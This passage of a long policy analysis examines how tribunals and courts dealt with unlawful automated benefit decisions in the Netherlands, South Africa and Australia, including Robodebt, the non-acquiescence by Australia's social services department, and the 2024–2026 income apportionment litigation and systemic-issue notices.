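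He also says that the Division saw only "the tip of the iceberg". It decided about 100 childcare benefit cases a year, while some 630,000 parents received the benefit in 2018. Many of the early cases involved fraud, and the lower courts, apart from Rotterdam, offered little resistance. But he concedes that the Division could have changed course earlier. He considers its original reading of the Childcare Act unfortunate, but thinks the new reading of Article 26 still fits the text poorly.

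Van de Beeten and van de Beeten (2021), in *Driemaal is (geen) scheepsrecht*, reject the idea that parliament had ordered full recovery. They rely on the legal scholar Damen's argument that Article 26 made the parent liable for the whole amount but did not oblige the authority to collect all of it. Similarly, a bank that is owed a full loan can agree to accept less. They also point out that members of parliament hardly discussed recovery when they passed the act, and that their debate about a hardship clause concerned who should qualify for benefits.

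They also offer some evidence from practice. In 2008 the authority waived almost €60,000 of benefit debts. That December the Division ruled that Article 26 was mandatory, and the authors think this ruling probably taught officials they had no discretion. The waivers suggest that officials had not always read the law so strictly, but the evidence is not conclusive, because the national audit office considered the waivers unlawful.

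The Venice Commission partly agrees with van Ettekoven about Article 26, and van de Beeten and van de Beeten criticise the commission for treating that article as the source of the whole problem. But the commission also notes that the Division was used to weighing proportionality in other benefit disputes, and it concludes that the courts "did not intervene decisively" against the authority's interpretation.

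The strongest evidence that the judges had a choice is that they reinterpreted the existing law in 2019, months before parliament passed a hardship clause in 2020. For the Childcare Act, even van Ettekoven accepts that another reading had been available in 2011. His defence is more persuasive on Article 26, where legal scholars still disagree. But if the authority had first calculated a proportionate benefit under the Childcare Act, it would have had much less to reclaim under Article 26. In the example of the missing €200, the "entire amount" would have been €145.

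The lack of information explains the first years better than the later ones. By 2014 the Division had Rotterdam's arguments in writing, and by 2017 it had two official reports on the damage to families. De Bock criticises its judges for not responding adequately to these objections and for losing sight of whether their decisions were fair.

The appeals also did some harm. Bouwmeester argues that the Division's rulings reinforced the all-or-nothing approach because they held that the law required it. An official who doubted the policy before 2011 could have argued that it was only one interpretation of the law, but once the Division had approved it, the official would have had to argue against the highest administrative court.

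### The risk model and the legal rule

The Tax Authority trained its risk selection model on examples of correct and incorrect applications, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that this use of nationality was discriminatory and broke European data protection law.

The model affected who came under investigation, and the all-or-nothing rule determined what a parent lost if the investigators found a gap in the proof of payment. Either could affect a family without the other. The authority targeted the families in Eindhoven because of the childminding agency they used, while a parent selected by the model would have kept her benefit if she could prove every payment.

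Suppose two groups each have 1,000 parents, 100 of whom have a small gap in their records. The authority checks 20 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second. It will find about 20 of the parents with gaps in the first group and 5 in the second, and under the all-or-nothing rule all of them lose a year's benefit. About four times as many parents lose the benefit in the first group, although its members made no more mistakes.

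Like other discrimination that shows only across many cases, the influence of nationality on who was selected would be unlikely to come out in an individual appeal. Even if the judge knows about it, the gap in the parent's payments remains. The Division's 2019 reversal reduced what such a parent could lose but did not make the selection fair.

### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, for adults with little or no income. The grant paid R350 a month at first and R370 from April 2024. The South African Social Security Agency checks applicants against government databases, including tax and unemployment insurance records, and looks at deposits into their bank accounts. The income limit was R624 a month when campaigners challenged the system in court.

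These checks can go wrong even if every record is accurate. Suppose an unemployed woman's brother sends her R700 to buy medicine for their mother. Her bank account correctly shows the deposit, which is above the limit, but she has no income to live on. A database can also be out of date and show a job that someone has already lost.

Refused applicants could appeal to the Independent Tribunal for Social Assistance Appeals, but the grant's regulations did not let them submit new evidence. The woman in the example could not use her brother's explanation or the pharmacy receipt to show what the money was for. If the tribunal looked at the same bank data, it would see the same R700 and could in good faith reach the same wrong conclusion. This could happen even if its members were fully independent and disagreed with the agency about the law.

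The South African failure differs from the Dutch one. A Dutch judge could know how much a mother had paid and still take away her benefit, so better evidence would have helped her only if it showed she had paid in full. The South African applicant might win under the existing income limit if the tribunal could read her receipt. Raising the limit would also help her, but not an applicant with larger bank deposits.

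The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations in court. They objected to the ban on new evidence, and to online-only applications, bank checks and a definition of income broad enough to include occasional help from relatives. In January 2025 Judge Twala of the High Court in Pretoria ruled in their favour. The government sought leave to appeal, which in South Africa normally suspends a ruling until the application and any appeal are decided.

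## Whether a ruling changes the next decision: Robodebt

Members of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal could accept new evidence, which South Africa's grant tribunal could not. Many also rejected the agency's rule, which the highest Dutch court refused to do until 2019. People whose Robodebt appeals reached the tribunal therefore had a good chance of winning. When they won, the government corrected their debts but continued to average other people's income.

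The Department of Human Services ran Centrelink and raised the debts, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for social security law and policy.

### What the tribunal members held

To claim money back, the department had to establish that someone had earned too much in particular fortnights. It couldn't do that from an annual total, as the averaging example showed. The legal scholar Joel Townsend made the same point to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers.

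Tribunal members began setting aside averaged debts for this reason in 2016. Carney, who sat on the tribunal, gave the most important early ruling on 8 March 2017. (His later research on Robodebt is partly about his own decisions.) He held that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law, and that recipients did not have to disprove a debt the department had not proved. He directed the department to recalculate without averaging, using fortnightly pay records that it had the legal power to obtain.

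Before ruling, Carney ordered the department to answer several questions of law and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend. In the speech *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, Kyrou (2024), the judge who then headed the tribunal, said the department's written submissions left out two of the questions and did not consider whether averaging was lawful.

Officials defended averaging as a "last resort", arguing that the department used it only when a recipient had not supplied better information, and that a decision-maker may act on the best evidence available. The argument has some appeal, since people shouldn't be able to escape a real debt by ignoring letters. But an averaged figure can't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight, even when the file contains no other evidence. The department could also have asked the employer, as its staff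 had done before Robodebt.

It had good reason to do so. In 2014 its own analysis found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The summary also explains when averaging was legitimate. For example, if a recipient confirmed that she had earned a regular wage throughout the period, the average would match her real income.

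### How many rulings there were

The royal commission counted 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 in which the tribunal doubted a debt because the department had averaged income to calculate all or part of it. Bill Shorten, the minister for government services, put the number at 424 in an answer to parliament, reproduced in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Both numbers are for the same kind of case, and the difference is too small to affect the argument.

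Neither figure is a count of rulings that the scheme was illegal, because a member could find an averaged debt unreliable without deciding whether the law ever allowed averaging. Some members did decide that question, including Carney, who ruled averaging unlawful five times in 2017. The count also continues past November 2019, when the government stopped relying on averages alone, so the later decisions could not have served as warnings.

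In about 114 other decisions, tribunal members accepted averaging as appropriate in the circumstances. The Canberra Times reported that the royal commission found these decisions, unlike Carney's, did not consider the statutory provisions and legal principles that might make averaging unlawful. Some may still have been right on their facts if the recipients had steady pay. The decisions are only weak evidence that the tribunal was divided on the law.

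The two groups total 545 decisions, of which 79 per cent went against averaging. The total is higher than the 400 or so cases implied by Carney's appeal rate of one in 2,000, but it would still be only about one case for every 1,460 debts.

### How the department obeyed the rulings and kept averaging

The tribunal's first-tier procedures made non-acquiescence easy. Hearings were private, and usually only the applicant took part. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, and each one settled only the case before it. Either side could ask the second tier to decide the case again. Both sides had to attend those hearings, and the tribunal usually published the decisions.

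When the department lost at the first tier, one of its lawyers advised on whether to appeal. The lawyer who examined Carney's ruling of 8 March 2017 found no legal error and no grounds for an appeal, and a colleague agreed. Elizabeth Bundy, who managed the department's appeals branch, later accepted that not appealing amounted to admitting the ruling was correct.

The department then followed the tribunal's directions in that one case, for example by obtaining other evidence of the person's earnings, but its software continued to average other people's income. The next person to appeal could not look up the earlier rulings, and the department did not mention them to her or to the member hearing her case.

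The royal commission concluded that this silence breached the department's duty to act as a model litigant, the standard of fair conduct that Australian governments must meet in legal proceedings. The department was supposed to help the tribunal reach the right decision. A tribunal member who knew that the department had repeatedly lost on averaging and never pursued an appeal would have had good reason to doubt its calculations. Some of the 114 decisions in favour of averaging might have gone against it.

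When a ruling went against averaging, only the department had a reason to challenge it, because the recipient had won. Recipients who lost could ask for a second review, but they had little chance of discovering that hundreds of others had won.

It was also cheap for the government to lose cases without a published ruling. The unlawful debts averaged about A$2,200 each, so giving up 431 of them would have cost around A$950,000, out of a total of A$1.751 billion. A published ruling against averaging could have put the rest of that total at risk.

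In May 2018 an official recommended against challenging a ruling, warning that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole approach. Social Services discontinued an appeal against that ruling, and the government never took any appeal far enough to get a public decision on whether averaging was lawful.

One of the department's two main arguments for treating the rulings this way was that tribunal members disagreed about averaging. An agency can't follow contradictory decisions, and a first-tier ruling did not bind it in other cases. But the law required the secretary of Social Services to apply policy with "due regard" to relevant tribunal decisions, and the two departments had agreed to consider appeals when a significant point of law needed clarifying. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, Human Services should have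 referred the rulings to Social Services for a possible appeal and should not have disregarded them by continuing to average.

The other argument was that an appeal would put a vulnerable person through a second hearing. That is a real burden, particularly when the person has no lawyer and has already won. The royal commission doubted that this concern was the true motive, and held that even if it was, it could not be the most important consideration when the legality of a government programme was at stake. The department needed only one contested case to settle the question and could have looked for an applicant who was willing to take part.

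### Who knew about the rulings

Bundy told the royal commission that she had never read the ruling of 8 March 2017. She said her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). She had not read the 2014 legal advice against averaging either, and had assumed that "these things had been resolved".

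If the branch had divided 13,000 decisions evenly, each member would have had about 33 a year to read, on top of their other work. But Bundy didn't need to read them all to find the ruling of 8 March. In April and May 2017 she sent Musolino, the department's chief counsel, summaries of tribunal cases about the online debt system. The May version included the ruling, with a note that there were no grounds for appeal.

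The royal commission inferred that the importance of these cases had been obvious to Bundy. It said she failed to follow them up because of a culture in which officials could not reflect critically on challenges to the scheme. Musolino accepted that she had failed to set up a system for monitoring legal issues in tribunal decisions.

The Attorney-General's Department reports that the two departments had a procedure for managing individual tribunal decisions, but no way of reviewing them together or raising important ones with senior staff. A lawyer could correctly advise that there was no ground for appeal without anyone asking what the ruling meant for thousands of other debts. The secretary of Social Services, who had the legal duty to consider the tribunal's decisions, did not hear of the adverse ones.

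Better circulation might not have been enough, however. In early 2018 one of Carney's decisions reached Renée Leon, the new secretary of Human Services, who had the power to act on it. She asked Musolino, "Did we make an error?" Musolino replied that the department had made none, because it had based its decision on the information it had at the time. This was a bad reason not to act, but the royal commission thought it reasonable for Leon to rely on Musolino's advice so early in the job.

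The officials could also cite a report from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about federal agencies, against the tribunal's rulings. The Ombudsman's office was examining the scheme, including its legality, when Carney ruled in March 2017. Social Services at first withheld the 2014 legal advice from the investigation. When the office pressed for it, senior officials handed it over but falsely said that the department had since changed the proposal to deal with the problem.

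The Ombudsman sent out a draft report two days after Carney's ruling. In the final version, published in April, the Ombudsman accepted that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers and officials cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

In March 2026 the federal anti-corruption commission, the NACC (2026), found that Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary of Social Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It did not refer her to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

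### The lawsuits that ended averaging

On 4 February 2019 a recipient named Masterton asked the Federal Court to review the decision to raise a debt against her. Five days later the department recalculated the debt. In March the Australian Government Solicitor, which provides legal services to the government, advised that she had good prospects. Her income had not been steady, so averaging could not establish a debt, and no law allowed the department to treat it as proof of one.

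The department used other evidence to reduce her debt to nil, hoping to end the case, rather than concede that averaging was unlawful or argue the point in court. This was much like its response to the tribunal's rulings, and the royal commission concluded that the department was trying to avoid a court decision on averaging.

The approach worked less well this time. The government's lawyers had recommended asking the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, about the scheme as a whole. On 6 June a second recipient, Deanna Amato, brought her own case, so clearing Masterton's debt would leave the legal question open.

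The department took five months to prepare and deliver its request to the Solicitor-General, whose opinion arrived on 24 September 2019. He advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt or its amount without further evidence that the person had earned a consistent income over the same period. On 11 October another legal adviser told the department that it had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim. The responsible minister, Stuart Robert, did not learn of the Solicitor-General's opinion until 29 October. On 19 November he announced that the government would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income.

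The Federal Court made its orders in Amato's case on 27 November with the agreement of both sides, including a declaration that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. The court had not heard the two sides argue about averaging. The minister had already announced the end of the practice because the government faced the prospect of a public defeat with consequences for every other debt.

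The lawsuits also forced the department to look for a legal defence. It could lose at the tribunal's first tier without turning up, but in the Federal Court it had to answer Masterton's case. The government's lawyers concluded within eight weeks that her argument was strong. The government had taken 17 months after Carney's first ruling to get outside legal advice on averaging.

An earlier lawsuit might have ended the scheme sooner. Carney cites *Green v Daniels*, a 1977 case about the government's refusal to pay unemployment benefit to school leavers over the summer. The High Court ruled on that dispute within months.

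Robodebt recipients also began a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, on the day of the minister's announcement. They claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that the government had kept money it had no right to. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on that claim. The government then announced that it would refund debts it had calculated wholly or partly by averaging, and cancel any still unpaid. About 381,000 people were due refunds totalling A$746 million.

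Most of these people had never appealed to the tribunal. The refunds corrected their debts, which hundreds of tribunal rulings had not done.

The government settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. The claimants later appealed, arguing that the compensation was inadequate. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a settlement of that appeal worth a further A$475 million. By then, someone who received an unlawful debt in 2016 had waited about ten years for the last part of the compensation. Carney puts the total cost of the refunds, cancelled debts and settlements at A$2.4 billion.

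### How many debts came after the warnings

Robodebt averaged about 183,000 debts a year, or roughly 15,300 a month. The table applies that average to the time between each warning and the minister's announcement on 19 November 2019.

| Warning | Date | Months until the announcement | Estimated debts raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carney's first ruling | 8 March 2017 | 32 | 495,000 |
| Draft advice from an outside law firm | 14 August 2018 | 15 | 230,000 |
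| Advice from the government's lawyers on Masterton | 27 March 2019 | 8 | 120,000 |
| Solicitor-General's opinion | 24 September 2019 | 2 | 28,000 |

These estimates assume debts were raised at a steady pace, but the scheme began with small trials in 2015 and grew rapidly when the online system opened fully in September 2016. The number of debts raised after March 2017 could therefore be higher than 495,000. Counting from the first adverse rulings in 2016 would also raise the figure, but the date of the first ruling matters less than the date when a tribunal member clearly explained the legal fault.

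Counts of people provide a rough check. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people through the online system, which leaves about 334,000 of the Federal Court's total of 433,000. Some of those 334,000 received their debts before the online system opened, and others in the six weeks before Carney's ruling.

At that stage the department was sending up to 20,000 notices a week, and 76 per cent of people in the online system ended up with an averaged debt. At that pace, those six weeks would have added about 87,000 people. That would still leave around 247,000, minus those caught in the early trials. Using the royal commission's total of 526,000 people would add another 93,000.

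About half a million debts is thus a reasonable estimate for the period after the March 2017 ruling. In the financial years from 2017–18 to 2019–20, the department still used averaging in 52 to 66 per cent of the debts it calculated.

### Whether the rulings had a delayed effect

The tribunal's rulings may have helped to end Robodebt indirectly. The government did not renew Carney's term on the tribunal when it expired in September 2017. The royal commission did not find enough evidence to conclude that the government was trying to prevent scrutiny. Carney told The Canberra Times that he was pleased, because leaving let him criticise the scheme publicly sooner.

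In April 2018 he published an article setting out the legal case against averaging. A tribunal member relied on it in another ruling, which Human Services referred to Social Services in mid-2018. The article and the ruling led Social Services to seek advice from the law firm Clayton Utz. The firm's draft advice, which arrived in August, accepted the argument that officials had ignored in a private ruling. It concluded that the law did not allow the department to determine someone's benefit by averaging their income from tax records.

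Kristin Lumley, an official at Social Services, had doubted the legality of averaging since early 2017 and had once asked unsuccessfully for outside advice. After the draft arrived, she compiled a folder of all the legal advice on Robodebt for a senior manager, and in December she raised the matter again. The department paid the firm's bill, but nobody asked the firm to finalise its advice. The manager later left, and averaging continued for more than a year after the draft arrived.

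A delayed effect is more plausible if the rulings supplied the argument that Masterton and Amato used in court. Carney's article appeared ten months before Masterton sued, and her case depended on the same question. Carney had seen the department's calculations in individual appeals while it was keeping the details of its method secret. Without those appeals, a critic outside government would have had less information about the method.

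But the argument was also available outside the tribunal. Lawyers at Social Services had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The barrister Peter Hanks criticised the scheme's legality at a conference in July 2017, and Musolino sent the secretary of Human Services a summary that evening. A recipient's lawyer could also have found the main point in the Social Security Act, which required the department to use fortnightly income.

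The rulings probably made a court challenge somewhat easier to prepare, but there is little reason to think they would have ended averaging without one. The government ignored the same legal conclusion when it came from its own lawyers, the tribunal and an outside firm. It changed course only when two recipients took it to court and its lawyers advised that it would probably lose.

In a passage quoted by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the Federal Court judge in the class action wrote in 2021 that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions or appealing them to a court. By then the rulings were useful as evidence that the government had been warned repeatedly, but it had already raised the debts.

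## Whether stronger tribunals fixed the problem: Australia from 2024 to 2026

On 14 October 2024 the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the tribunal whose Robodebt rulings the government had ignored. Parliament gave the new tribunal powers meant to apply lessons from one appeal to other people's cases. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Administrative Review Tribunal Bill 2023*, officials told a parliamentary inquiry that the new mechanisms would work together "so that you don't have to wait three years" to see whether something was working.

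The first dispute to test these powers was about income apportionment, a method of calculating benefit debts that was older than Robodebt's averaging and affected more people.

### What changed in October 2024

The old tribunal did not publish first-tier decisions, which made the Robodebt rulings easy to ignore. Its replacement can publish any decision and must publish those that raise significant legal issues or have major implications for government policy, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Overview Administrative Review Tribunal legislation*. The new tribunal would have to publish a ruling like Carney's of March 2017, provided someone there recognised its importance.

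The tribunal also has a Guidance and Appeals Panel, which hears significant cases and corrects material errors in other members' decisions. The panel must publish its rulings. Special rules restrict access to it in social security cases, and the Administrative Review Council is considering whether those restrictions are appropriate.

The most direct response to Robodebt is the president's new job of reporting systemic issues. The president, Kyrou (2026), writes in *Identifying and Notifying Systemic Issues* that he treats an issue as systemic if it is common to a number of decisions, harms the people concerned, and comes from an agency's repeated use of the same policy, practice or reading of the law. The tribunal finishes more than 65,000 cases a year, too many for any president to spot every pattern himself. The leaders of its jurisdictional areas must report patterns to him, and he has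 asked all members and staff to look for them too.

Kyrou first invites the head of the agency to comment. If he then issues a notice, he sends it to the agency, the minister and the council, and publishes it. The agency or the minister has three months to tell the council what it has done or proposes to do, so an agency can meet the deadline with only a plan. The council can choose whether to hold an inquiry.

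Other parts of the old system survived. The government had proposed a single tier of review for social security, but Parliament kept two. The department still usually doesn't attend first-tier hearings, although the tribunal can order an agency to take part. The president also looks for patterns in cases that reach the tribunal, so this work misses people who are still waiting for an internal review. Basic Rights Queensland, an advice service, told the council that some of its clients wait six months or more for an internal review.

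### How apportionment worked

Until December 2020, the law counted wages in the fortnight in which a person "first earned, derived or received" them. This was hard to apply when an employer's pay week did not line up with the benefit fortnight, so the department spread the wages on each payslip evenly over the days it covered.

Suppose a woman's last fortnight on benefit ends on a Wednesday. Her payslip for that week, Monday to Sunday, shows $700 but not the days she worked. Under apportionment, the department divides the $700 by seven and assigns $100 to each day. It therefore counts $300 for the three days in her last benefit fortnight. If she started work on the Thursday, she earned nothing while on benefit.

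As in the earlier averaging example, the benefit in the table is $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Her employer pays her on the following Thursday, after her benefit has stopped.

| Basis for counting her wages | Income in her last benefit fortnight | Benefit due |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings, if she worked Thursday to Sunday | $0 | $600 |
| Actual earnings, if she worked Monday to Wednesday | $700 | $300 |
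| Apportionment | $300 | $500 |
| Date of payment | $0 | $600 |

If she received $600 and worked from Thursday, apportionment creates a debt of $100 that she does not owe. If she worked from Monday to Wednesday, it understates her debt by $200. The receipt method, as it became known, counts wages on the day she received them. It gives the right answer in the first case but misses the whole debt in the second. Nobody can tell which case applies without a record of the days she worked.

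Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026) accurately describes apportionment as averaging income across more than one fortnight. Apportionment spread the income on a payslip only over the days the payslip covered, so it usually moved money between neighbouring fortnights. Robodebt spread a year's wages over 26 fortnights and could record earnings in months when a person had no job. Apportionment's errors were smaller than Robodebt's, and some favoured the recipient.

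They were also far more common. The department estimates that apportionment affected up to 1.7 million people between 2003 and 2020, with debts of about $2.9 billion (Rudge and O'Donovan, *Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts*, 2026). Victoria Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026) gives a higher number in its title. When officials recalculated a sample of these debts by the receipt method, the total fell by about 7 per cent, which would be roughly $200 million if applied to the whole $2.9 billion.

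The government conceded in August 2023 that apportionment had been unlawful. It had stopped raising and reviewing the affected debts in July 2021, and it stopped collecting them in October 2023. It then had to decide how to recalculate them.

### A test case with three answers

Matthew Chaplin received youth allowance in 2014 and 2015 while working casual shifts at a grocery store. He reported his pay after tax instead of before tax, and the tribunal accepted that this was an honest mistake. Data matching with the tax office exposed the discrepancy in 2019, and the department used apportionment to calculate a debt of $911.98. The debt was later reduced to $806.16 using the receipt method. Chaplin had kept all his payslips, but they did not show which days he had worked, and his employer no longer had those records.

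In January 2024 a first-tier member of the old tribunal ruled that apportionment was lawful and the receipt method was not. The government had already conceded that apportionment was unlawful, and it wanted to use the receipt method for everyone else. The department asked for a second review. Because many other cases raised the same legal questions, the department, the tribunal and Chaplin, who had free legal help, agreed to treat the review as a test case.

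Chaplin argued that the department could count his wages only in the fortnight he earned them, and that if it could not show which fortnight that was, it could not count them at all. The department argued that when the evidence showed only the date of payment, it should use that date.

In August 2024, a three-member panel led by Kyrou rejected both arguments in a decision known by Chaplin's pseudonym, FTXB. It held that people earn wages when they become legally entitled to them, which for Chaplin was the end of each pay period. For his payslips, this produced the same debt as the department's method, $806.16, but the panel said the law did not permit the department's reading. Chaplin appealed to the Full Federal Court, and the department asked the court to uphold the debt on the department's interpretation.

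On 23 October, nine days after the new tribunal opened, the Department of Social Services said it was still confident in that interpretation. It had restarted some reviews and new debts in April, and now paused them again until the court ruled. If someone had compelling reasons to want a decision sooner, staff would review the debt on request, using the department's interpretation, not the tribunal's. They would tell the person about the court case and explain that the debt might change.

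This was a form of non-acquiescence, because the department was applying an interpretation the tribunal had just rejected. Unlike in Robodebt, the department had announced its position, stopped most of the work and put the question before a court. The next person to appeal could find the ruling and the department's reasons for disagreeing with it, neither of which they would have found during Robodebt.

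A person whose debt was on hold did not have to repay it, but she could not clear her name or reach the tribunal without an internal review. The department could make her wait, apply a ruling it thought a court would overturn, or apply its own view and warn her.

### The first systemic notice

Kyrou issued his first notice, the *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2024* (Kyrou, 2024), on 16 December 2024. He asked whether an agency should follow the tribunal's interpretation of a law in later cases until someone overturned it. He credited the department with acting openly and in good faith, and said the issue did not involve Robodebt-style averaging.

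The notice is weak evidence that the tribunal can now detect hidden patterns. Kyrou had led the panel in Chaplin's case, and the department had publicly announced that it would not follow the result, so nobody had to search thousands of files for long runs of identical earnings.

The Administrative Review Council's *Meeting of ARC 31 March 2025* (2025) reports that the ministers and the department replied and that the council decided against an inquiry. In May it chose to write general guidance for agencies. It published the guidance on 23 June 2026, eighteen months after the notice and six days after the High Court ended the dispute.

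A media release on the Administrative Review Council's *Statement of Position on Agency Implementation of Court and Tribunal Decisions* (2026) sets out what an agency may do if it disagrees with a ruling. It can appeal, ask for a stay (an order suspending the ruling), or pause other affected cases during the appeal. Otherwise the council expects it to apply the tribunal's interpretation to everyone, and it may not ignore the ruling. According to the release, the department appealed and paused cases but still used its own interpretation for people who asked for a decision. The release also mentions a separate case in which an agency publicly rejected a court's interpretation and said it would keep its existing practice until it won on appeal.

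The department's conduct during Robodebt would have breached the guidance, because it neither appealed to a court nor stopped averaging. It is less clear how an agency could be made to comply. Rudge and O'Donovan point out that a tribunal's interpretation of a statute, unlike a court's, does not bind the government in other cases.

### The department wins in court

In July 2025, the Full Federal Court unanimously rejected the tribunal's reading and held that a casual employee earns wages by doing the work. If the department had applied the FTXB ruling to everyone in the meantime, it would have used the rejected interpretation for almost eleven months.

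The judges disagreed about what to do when nobody knows on which days a person worked. Two of them allowed the department to use the date of payment, reasoning that Parliament could not have intended someone who under-reported income to benefit from missing records. The third, Justice Kennett, thought this contradicted the statute. He wrote that a person's entitlement in a given fortnight had one correct answer, which could not "wax and wane" with the surviving evidence. He thought officials should demand repayment of an amount only if they were satisfied that the person had been overpaid by that much.

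In June 2026 the High Court unanimously dismissed Chaplin's further appeal. According to the High Court of Australia's judgment summary, *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026), an official who is satisfied that someone received income but cannot tell when that person earned it must count it in the fortnight it was received. The department, not the tribunal, had therefore been right about the receipt method.

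Chaplin's argument resembled the one that defeated Robodebt, because in both cases the department lacked proof of what a person had earned in a particular fortnight. But a payslip shows how much an employer paid and when, and the statute mentioned income "received". Dividing an annual total by 26 does not show that the woman in the averaging example received $500 in any fortnight.

The ruling can still be hard on people with old debts. Before the High Court's decision, Rudge and O'Donovan argued that recipients should not bear the cost of gaps they did not cause. Employers have to keep pay records for only seven years, but Parliament removed the six-year limit on recovering social security debts in 2016. The Robodebt royal commission recommended restoring a limit, but the government has not done so. The government put the average age of the affected debts at 19 years in the Department of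 Social Services' statement after the Full Court's ruling, *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*.

An agency that resists a tribunal's ruling may therefore be right, and a rule requiring agencies to accept their first defeat would have entrenched a mistake here. But the agency should let a court settle the question. The apportionment dispute reached the High Court less than 22 months after the tribunal's test-case ruling. During Robodebt, the department avoided a court ruling for longer than that after Carney's first decision, and kept raising debts throughout.

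### Parliament changes the law during the appeal

On 6 November 2025, the High Court agreed to hear Chaplin's case. On 26 November, Parliament passed a bill that would settle most of the dispute whatever the judges decided. It became law on 4 December as the *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025*.

The Act declares that no past decision is invalid merely because the department used apportionment. It also lays down how officials and the tribunal must treat old wages in new decisions:

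1. If they know the benefit period in which the person earned the wages, they count them there.
2. If they know only the pay period, they use apportionment.
3. If they know neither, they count the wages when the person received them.

Chaplin's payslips showed his pay periods but not his working days, so a new decision on a debt like his would use apportionment, the method the government had conceded was unlawful. The High Court upheld the receipt method six months later, but by then the Act had made it a last resort.

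The Act expressly excludes Robodebt's averaging, so those debts remain unlawful. It also preserves some existing rights to sue under the general law. But it made a successful appeal much less useful. The department told the High Court that even if Chaplin won, the tribunal would have to recalculate his debt under the new rules. Rudge and O'Donovan thought a complete victory might still have reduced the debt to zero, though the department could then have tried to raise a new one.

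Parliament could have waited a few months for the High Court before legislating. By acting first, it ensured that the government would keep most of the money even if the judges found that the government had never been entitled to it. There was a case for legislating, because hundreds of thousands of small debts had been on hold for years, the records were often gone, and recalculating each debt could have cost more than it was worth. The government also described apportionment as a genuine misinterpretation of the law that had spared recipients paperwork.

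In return, people can apply for one-off payments. Michael Lye, the head of the department, puts these at up to $600 for each eligible debt. Rudge and O'Donovan, who give the minimum as $200, consider the payments inadequate for most debts because the cap applies however large the debt was. If the average reduction of 7 per cent is used, this criticism holds mainly for large debts. The median affected debt was $330, so a 7 per cent reduction would have been worth about $23, and the reduction exceeds $600 only for debts above about $8,600. But apportionment inflated some people's debts by much more than the average, and the comparison assumes that the receipt method gives the right answer.

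Some people also had criminal convictions. Prosecutors identified 159 people charged between May 2018 and May 2023 whose debts were affected by apportionment. The Act provides no way to re-examine those convictions. Anyone who accepts a payment must release the government from all liability, and Rudge and O'Donovan warn that this release could block a criminal appeal.

### The second notice

Kyrou's second notice is better evidence that the new system can find problems. A tribunal registry worker noticed that many applicants with family payment debts were complaining that the tax office had taken their tax refunds to pay off the debts. Some had been relying on the refunds for school or medical costs.

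The process was automatic and, according to the *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2025* (Kyrou, 2025), took no account of hardship, even where Services Australia had agreed to a repayment plan or a pause. The tax office made about 185,000 such deductions in 2023–24 and 156,000 in 2024–25. Its letters did not explain how to challenge the deductions.

People who went to the tribunal anyway ran into a gap in its jurisdiction. The Department of Social Services argued that the tax commissioner had made the decision, so there was no departmental decision to review. When the tribunal moved cases to its tax division, the commissioner argued that no law made the deduction reviewable. In some cases the commissioner returned the money and the applicant withdrew, so the tribunal did not rule on whether it could hear such cases.

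In the past, these settlements would have helped only the people who received them. This time, the staff member saw them as part of a pattern, and the notice made it public. A senior tax official conceded that the shortcomings were significant and needed urgent attention. The council opened an inquiry in November 2025.

The effect of the notice is less clear. The tax office (ATO, 2025) responded that it had been working on the problem with other agencies since May 2024, more than a year before Kyrou wrote to it. The inquiry was still running in July 2026. At the 2024–25 rate, the tax office would have made well over 100,000 more deductions between the notice and that date, unless it had changed the process.

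The council has also been slow to finish its wider inquiry into social security appeals. Its report was due by 30 June 2026, according to the Administrative Review Council's *Social Security Inquiry*, but members were still discussing how to complete it a month later.

### Errors that no appeal brought to light

The tribunal can report only the patterns it sees. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a largely automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements. A 2022 law change gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a person's payment, but the system kept cancelling payments without anyone exercising that discretion. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the system had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people in this way between April 2022 and July 2024.

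Tribunal cases did not uncover the fault. A jobseeker who disputes a cancellation would naturally argue that she kept the appointment or had a good excuse. She cannot know whether an official considered her circumstances before the payment stopped. She may also find it quicker to claim again than to appeal.

Agencies also have to learn from the cases they lose. In its 2024 study of merits review, the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined how four agencies did this: Services Australia, the Department of Home Affairs, the disability insurance agency and the workers' compensation body Comcare. They accounted for about 96 per cent of applications to the old tribunal. The investigators read internal documents and held 14 interviews, mostly with operational staff.

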